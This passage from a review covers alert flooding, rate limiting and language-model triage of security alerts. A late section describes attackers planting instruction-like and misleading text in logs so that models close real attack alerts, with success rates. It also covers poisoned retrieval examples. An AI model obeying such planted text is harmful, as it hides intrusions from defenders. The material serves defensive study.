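| One per alert type | 100 types equally | 60,000 | Passes, among 60,000 others |
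| One per source | One address | 650 | Passes if it has another address |
| One per source | A new forged address each time | 60,000 | Passes, among 60,000 others |

Separate buckets work well against a simple flood. But if the attacker spreads the flood across 100 types, each bucket receives one alert a second, which matches its refill rate, so none are dropped. Forged addresses are even more effective, since every new address starts with a full bucket. Stick varied both the type and the address. The operator can add an overall bucket behind the separate ones, but then a real alert again has only about a 1% chance of getting through.

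An attacker who knows that each alert type has its own bucket can also flood only the type that the real attack will trigger. The analysts would then see 650 alerts of that type, probably not including the one for the real attack.

### Linking alerts before limiting them

Tedesco and Aickelin therefore put the buckets inside a program that correlates alerts as they arrive. The program uses an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a particular network. For each step, the graph lists what the intruder needs beforehand and what they gain.

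Suppose an intruder can reach a company's customer database only from its public web server. The graph then has one step for breaking into the web server and another for attacking the database from there. When an alert about the database arrives, the program looks for an earlier alert about the web server and links the two. Each step has its own bucket, so 60,000 false alerts about the web server can't use up the database's tokens. The program keeps only the latest alert for each step, which stops a flood from filling its memory or pushing out alerts about earlier steps. Alerts that match no step go through separate buckets, one for each detection rule.

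Tedesco and Aickelin tested this on a real flood recorded during a hacking contest at the Defcon conference. The flood ran at about 7,343 packets a second, and the detector had around 1,600 rules. Each bucket held 20 tokens and gained two a second.

| | Without buckets | With buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300,741 | 696 |
| Data stored | 475 MB | 1.1 MB |
| Processing time | 18.5 seconds | 12.8 seconds |

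The buckets removed 99.8% of the alerts, and the detector could have kept working through a much longer flood. But the recording contained no multi-step attacks, so the researchers had to add suitable steps to the graph themselves. The test therefore doesn't show whether analysts would still see a real intrusion. The researchers also acknowledged that surplus alerts could still make the graphs very confusing.

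The method depends on a complete and current graph. An attack on a newly discovered flaw matches no step in the graph, so its alert competes for the tokens of a single rule. An attacker who can guess the graph could also fake an alert for every step, giving analysts convincing evidence of an intrusion that never happened.

Newer systems learn which alerts belong together. DeepCASE, for example, groups security events that occur in similar contexts, so analysts can label whole groups instead of single events. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it cut analysts' work by more than 90% in its own evaluation, but an attacker could in theory mislead it by injecting events.

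### Dropping, counting or storing the surplus

A bucket only determines which alerts are surplus, so the operator must also decide what to do with them. In their other paper, Tedesco and Aickelin compared the options on what appears to be the same recording, this time with one bucket for all the flood's alerts. The bucket held ten tokens, gained one a second, and let through 109 of 300,299 alerts.

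| Surplus alerts | Total storage | What the analyst can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.17 MB | Everything, including how many there were |
| Keep the first and count the rest | 0.17 MB | When each one came, and any differences |
| Keep the first, a count and the times | 0.75 MB | Any other differences |
| Store all, compressed with gzip | 5.4 MB | Nothing |
| Store all, uncompressed | 472 MB | Nothing |

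Counting repeated alerts takes no more space than dropping them, so there is little reason to drop them without a count. An analyst who sees a message such as "repeated 300,000 times" also knows that a flood is under way. But the sizes for the two counting methods are calculations that assume identical alerts. If the attacker varies the addresses, as Stick did, a summary must either store each address or lose it, and one of them might belong to the real attacker.

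Storing every alert avoids this loss. At the rate of the 80-second flood, an hour of alerts would take about 240 MB compressed, which is cheap to store today. The operator can show analysts a count and keep the full alerts in a searchable archive, if the detector can write them fast enough.

Combining many alerts into one can hide which computers were targeted. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. If one attacker scanned 200 computers, the centre's monitoring software recorded a single alert without listing them. The researchers could identify the target in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts. They searched the centre's connection logs for the missing addresses, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. They could not do this for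 older alerts because the centre deletes those logs after two years to save space.

### How many alerts there are, and how many are false

Many security operations centres, the teams that read an organisation's alerts, are overloaded even without an attacker's flood. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey that found an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. Each person therefore investigated about 229 alerts a day, or one every two minutes over eight hours. Prophet Security's survey, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), found that a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average. At that speed, seven people could handle 45 alerts a day, so most of the investigations in the Ponemon survey must have been brief checks.

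For such a team, the flood in the example would add two weeks' worth of alerts in ten minutes. With the token bucket, it would add 15% to one day's load.

The surveys give very different figures for the typical number of alerts a day. Prophet Security found a median of about 100 but a mean of nearly 1,000, because a few organisations receive so many. A Vectra AI survey, reported by Techzine, put the number at 2,992 in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, with 63% unaddressed. Companies that sell AI products for this problem ran or paid for all three surveys. However, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) also found that false positives were the leading operational burden.

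The share of alerts that are false is harder to determine. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The number in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measurement; the analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

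Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these "false positives" are benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an attack alert. The team couldn't turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

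The supercomputing centre's data show how much the definition matters. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied alerts at a commercial security centre that counts only successful attacks as real and does not report most failed ones. By that definition, 99.99% of the alerts were false or unexplained. At least 27% were real if failed attacks are also counted. One client, a large educational institution, accounted for more than 28 million alerts.

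The supercomputing centre received about 24,000 alerts a day in this period and caused some of the surges itself. Testers it had hired set off 2.7 million alerts, 92% of them related to Log4j, a serious software flaw disclosed in late 2021. One source made attempts on 573 days, more than any other, and was a scanner that one of the centre's staff had set up without documenting it.

A system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for nine people. But about four in ten of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, so it may have blocked some legitimate sources. Better sorting would not have helped with four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, because the network alerts could not have revealed them.

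Overloaded analysts often write exceptions that silence a noisy rule for certain addresses or programs. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exceptions persist and accumulate in collections of detection rules. An attacker who floods analysts with one type of alert may therefore gain more from the exception they write afterwards than from the confusion during the flood.

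## Language models that sort alerts

A team that can't read all its alerts can have a language model read them first. The model receives the alert, the log entries behind it and context such as the job and usual working hours of the person involved. It then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. Wrongly closing an alert is usually worse than passing one on unnecessarily, because nobody may ever look at the closed alert again.

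### A test with known attacks

Real organisations rarely know which attacks they missed, so *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log. The simulator adds attacks and harmless events that resemble them, such as engineers using emergency access during a genuine incident, and records which are which.

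The detector in front of the model combines weak signals. Each signal about a person, device or program raises its risk *r*:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

A signal's weight *w* is *s* ÷ (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is its score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.2 if it fires 30 times. Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 bring the risk to 0.7, which is enough for an alert. Without new signals, the risk halves every six hours. On a typical day, 422,509 log events produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts.

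Canale gave each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, to two Google models, the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4. Each model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. An answer of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

The scored period lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. The detector found 39 of them, a recall of 0.53, and raised 32.7 false alerts a day. Flash-lite cut the false alerts to 2.7 a day and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3. But flash-lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, which lowered recall to 0.30, and Gemini 4 did so for 12, which lowered it to 0.37.

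Neither model made up any of the events it cited. Without the information about people and devices, flash-lite's recall fell further, to 0.21. In six of the 65 alerts about real attacks, the limit of 25 events left the model with no events that belonged to an attack.

### What a missed attack has to cost

Canale then added a closing policy, a simple program that can overrule the model. It lets the model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score is below 0.9. All other alerts go to an analyst. With flash-lite, the policy recovered six of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false alerts a day.

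Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alert. The table gives a false alert a weight of 1 and a missed attack a weight of *K*. The last column divides the number of lost attacks by 1.5 to get a daily figure.

| Setting | False alerts a day | Detected attacks lost | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 | 2.7 + 11.3*K* |
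| Flash-lite with closing policy | 7.3 | 11 | 7.3 + 7.3*K* |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 | 3.3 + 8*K* |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 | 9.3 + 6*K* |
| Gemini 4, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 | 2.0 + 6*K* |

If flash-lite is the only model available, it works best without the policy when *K* is below about 1.2 and with the policy when *K* is between 1.2 and 3.5. Above 3.5, using no model is better. The last setting in the table beats all the others that use a model, but it is better than no model only if a missed attack does less harm than about five false alerts.

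Hardly any company would put the cost of a missed attack that low, but the simulated company also faces 49 attacks a day. If a real company faced one a week, with the same number of false alerts and the same share of attacks lost, the last setting would pay off as long as a missed attack cost less than handling about 1,700 false alerts. That is about $44,000 if each false alert takes $25 of an analyst's time. The model costs less than a dollar a day. A company that could lose millions to ransomware should have analysts read every alert, if they can.

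Many teams can't investigate every alert. The teams in the Ponemon survey investigated only 37% of theirs. If they chose those alerts at random, they would miss 63% of the attacks that trigger only one alert, so even a model that loses 23% of detected attacks could be an improvement.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single alert. If *p* is the probability that the alert is a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(missed attack), and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alert). Escalating is therefore cheaper when

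*p* > *C*(false alert) ÷ [*C*(false alert) + *C*(missed attack)]

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied this threshold to two ordinary classifiers. When a missed attack counts as ten times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 9.1%. They also escalate uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 45% and 55%, but these are already above the threshold and would go to an analyst anyway.

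By this formula, Canale's confidence cutoff of 0.9 suits a company for which a missed attack costs nine times as much as a false alert. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much, the cutoff would have to be 0.999. The rule also works only if the stated confidence is accurate. The Brier score is one measure of this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

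### A better detector in front of the model

Improving the detector helped more than the closing policy did. In the pipeline that Canale recommends, risk spreads between linked people, devices and programs, so one attack usually raises several alerts. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close them only under the closing policy.

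In three simulations, this detector found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of these whatever the model answered, and the other 25 depended on its answer. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale then fixed the design and ran three new simulations, in which Gemini 4 missed four of 23. At one attack a week, using the model in the new simulations would be worthwhile if a missed attack did less harm than about 5,400 false alerts, three times the earlier figure.

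A model can't find attacks that never raised an alert. In the first three simulations, the pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned its rules for, but only 17% of the others.

### Training a small model to sort alerts

A company may not want to send its logs to an outside provider, so Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 alerts with known answers. Canale used two training methods. The first, supervised training, teaches the model to reproduce the correct answers. The second, reinforcement learning, has the model try different answers and rewards good ones. Canale then tested the model on attack types that were in the training data and on types that were not.

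| Training | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | Attack alerts closed, unseen types | False alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

A second supervised pass reduced wrong closures without letting more false alerts through. Reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind, and wrong closures rose most for attacks that weren't in the training data. When the training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%, though Canale ran that test only once. A company that tested its model only on familiar attacks could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had made it safer.

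The rewards may explain the result. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alert there. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing it earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. That threshold is right only if missing an attack is 1.5 times as bad as reviewing a false alert. Canale tried a 5-point penalty for closing an attack, which lowers the threshold to about 15%, but wrong closures of unseen types fell clearly in only one of two runs.

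The test of unseen types used just 83 alerts, and 56 of them were about the use of emergency access without an incident. The percentages could be quite different with another mix of attacks.

The trained models also output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because all their training examples had that value, so the policy's confidence check never stopped them. Canale suggests calculating confidence from something other than the model's text, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

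### Why agents close real attacks

Some systems let the model search the logs itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts from a recorded test network, 225 of them caused by attacks. They compared five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single round of searches to repeated checks of its own answer. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The researchers found three problems:

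- **Empty searches.** One of the agents dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when it found at least one record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
- **Self-review.** When one agent reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
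- **Too little work before closing.** The agents searched about as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although only a dismissal ends the investigation.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to address these problems:

1. The first agent makes up to five searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
2. A second agent sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
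3. A third agent escalates the alert, closes it or orders another round of searches, up to a maximum of three rounds. To close the alert, it needs evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about $0.109 and took 12.7 seconds per alert, while the cheapest of the five older methods cost $0.016.

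The second and third agents may not be worth the extra text they use. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent caught 50 by itself, as many as the full system. The other two reduced false alerts from five to one but used more than five times as much text.

The main test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms and no language model. In a second, more varied scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

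### Better scores from other systems

Several other systems have higher scores than Canale's, but most of their tests were smaller or easier. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an agent that achieved perfect precision and recall on six invented alerts. The simple rules it outperformed missed only one attack.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of one set of alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96%. Half of these alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than most teams see. According to Tsegai and colleagues, each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic, so the models did not have to search a whole company's logs for it. On a second set, Claude caught four of five attacks and wrongly escalated three of 30 false alerts.

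In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in three to five short points. These models caught 93.5% of high-risk alerts and took 2.3 seconds per alert. On a dataset not used in training, they caught 68.3%, and training on 500 examples from that dataset raised this to 80.1%. As in Canale's tests, the result depended heavily on whether the model had already been exposed to similar attacks.

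*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses the most realistic alerts, which come from records of investigations at real companies. Its team of agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The team also had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for alerts that needed action (0.78 versus 0.66). But it took 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. The paper defines its false-positive rate in terms of wrong "non-actionable" verdicts, which would normally count as missed incidents, so it is unclear which error the team reduced.

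### Evidence that an attacker may have written

Logs contain text chosen by whoever used a program or sent a request, so an attacker may have written part of the evidence. Canale told the models to treat every field as data and never as an instruction. This kept most text that looked like an instruction from working as one. In a test that placed such text throughout the attacks' own events, flash-lite closed one attack because of it and Gemini 4 closed none.

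Misleading text without instructions was harder to defend against. Canale used a program that revised its text after seeing each verdict, and counted only attacks that the model had not already closed. Flash-lite closed 56% of these within eight attempts, or 30% with the closing policy. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four attempts, or 8% with the policy. These rates may be too high, because a real attacker usually can't see the verdicts. Even so, the results show that removing suspicious instructions from logs is not enough.

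The best protection is to base the policy for closing alerts on things the attacker can't write, such as the detector's risk score, the device inventory or the on-call schedule. It also helps if an attack raises several alerts. In Canale's recommended pipeline, the program targeted seven attacks and hid none of them. In two cases, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert that the attacker's text could not reach remained open.

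Some detectors also retrieve outside knowledge. Apurba and colleagues' detector searches a collection of 2,000 labeled network flows for the five most similar to a new flow, and a language model uses those five to classify it. If the collection includes shared data, some of its labels may be false.

Their defence gives each retrieved example a suspicion score and moves suspicious ones down the list instead of deleting them. The score has three parts: how little the example resembles the new flow, whether its label fits its content, and whether it contains text that looks like an instruction. For the second part, the defence compares the example with the average of each class:

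penalty = (distance to the labeled class − distance to the nearest class) ÷ distance to the labeled class

If an example labeled "benign" is at a distance of 1.0 from the benign average and 0.6 from the average of some attack class, the penalty is 0.4. The defence multiplies the total suspicion score by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the example's retrieval score.

The paper reports "recovery" of 100% when 1% of the collection is poisoned and 57% when 30% is poisoned, based on comparing the defended detector with an undefended one on clean data. The table instead compares F1 scores, averaged over all classes, at the same level of poisoning.

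| Poisoned examples added | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At 5% and above, the detector did slightly better without the defence. Moving suspicious examples down the list may also have displaced useful ones. Retrieving several examples gave much clearer protection. A hostile instruction in one of five retrieved examples changed 0.6% to 2.4% of the verdicts, compared with 35% to 55% when the model saw only that example.

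The detector was also weak to begin with. XGBoost, an ordinary classifier, scored 0.68 on the same flows. Apurba and colleagues therefore recommend using their system alongside such a classifier, not in place of it.

### When a flood uses up the budget

Reading an alert costs little, but an attacker can send many. The flood in the last section produced 60,000 alerts in ten minutes. At $0.109 each, reading them all with AIDA would cost $6,540. A daily limit of $500 would prevent that bill, but the flood would use it up in 46 seconds, and the model would read nothing else that day. A token bucket that passed 650 of the alerts would reduce the bill to $71, but a real alert that looked like the rest would again have only a 1% chance of getting through.

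The operator can avoid much of the cost by grouping matching alerts before the model reads them, and by giving each alert type its own share of the budget. The work on each alert also needs a limit. AIDA's rules allow at most 15 searches per alert, so a confusing one can't keep it busy indefinitely. The operator can also apply the closing policy first, so that the model doesn't read alerts it isn't allowed to close. This saved Canale 19% of the model calls without changing any outcome.

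A model on the company's own hardware has a fixed cost. Canale estimated about $190 for two days of a reserved graphics processor, compared with $2 for Gemini 4 at the normal alert rate. The small model could sort 11 alerts a second, so the flood would take an hour and a half to sort but would not increase the bill.

Putting a cheaper filter before the language model can also save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version of this for detecting misuse of Google's models. A small classifier handles the clear cases, and a language model reads only those near the classifier's threshold. The combination balanced cost and accuracy better than either did alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased errors.

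The first filter must not discard new kinds of attack. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested filters that chose which web requests to forward to a fast language model. Running the model on all ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. Each filter cut most of that cost by forwarding only the most suspicious 20%. The table shows how much of one attack type that was absent from training was still flagged.

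| First filter | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| None, the language model reads everything | 99% |
| Simple text model trained on known attacks | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a larger text model | 79% |
| Rules that score unusual requests, with no attack training | 97% |

The rules worked best, probably because they looked for anything unusual rather than for similarity to known attacks. With these rules applied first, the system flagged at least 89% of each unseen type of attack.

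Some alerts will still go unread during a large flood. Closing them automatically amounts to failing open, while sending them all to analysts passes the flood on to them. Canale compared similar choices for detectors that received more events than they could process. Queuing everything lost no attacks but caused delays of hours or days, whereas dropping the surplus kept delays to about a minute but lost attacks. Dropping only the least useful logs, 14% of the total, did not measurably reduce recall, but this was not enough under severe overload.

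For alerts, the operator can combine these approaches by sending the highest-risk ones to analysts and keeping the rest in a searchable queue, with a warning that the model has stopped reading alerts. The system should label the queued alerts "unread", not "benign", so that a later filter isn't trained to treat them as harmless.
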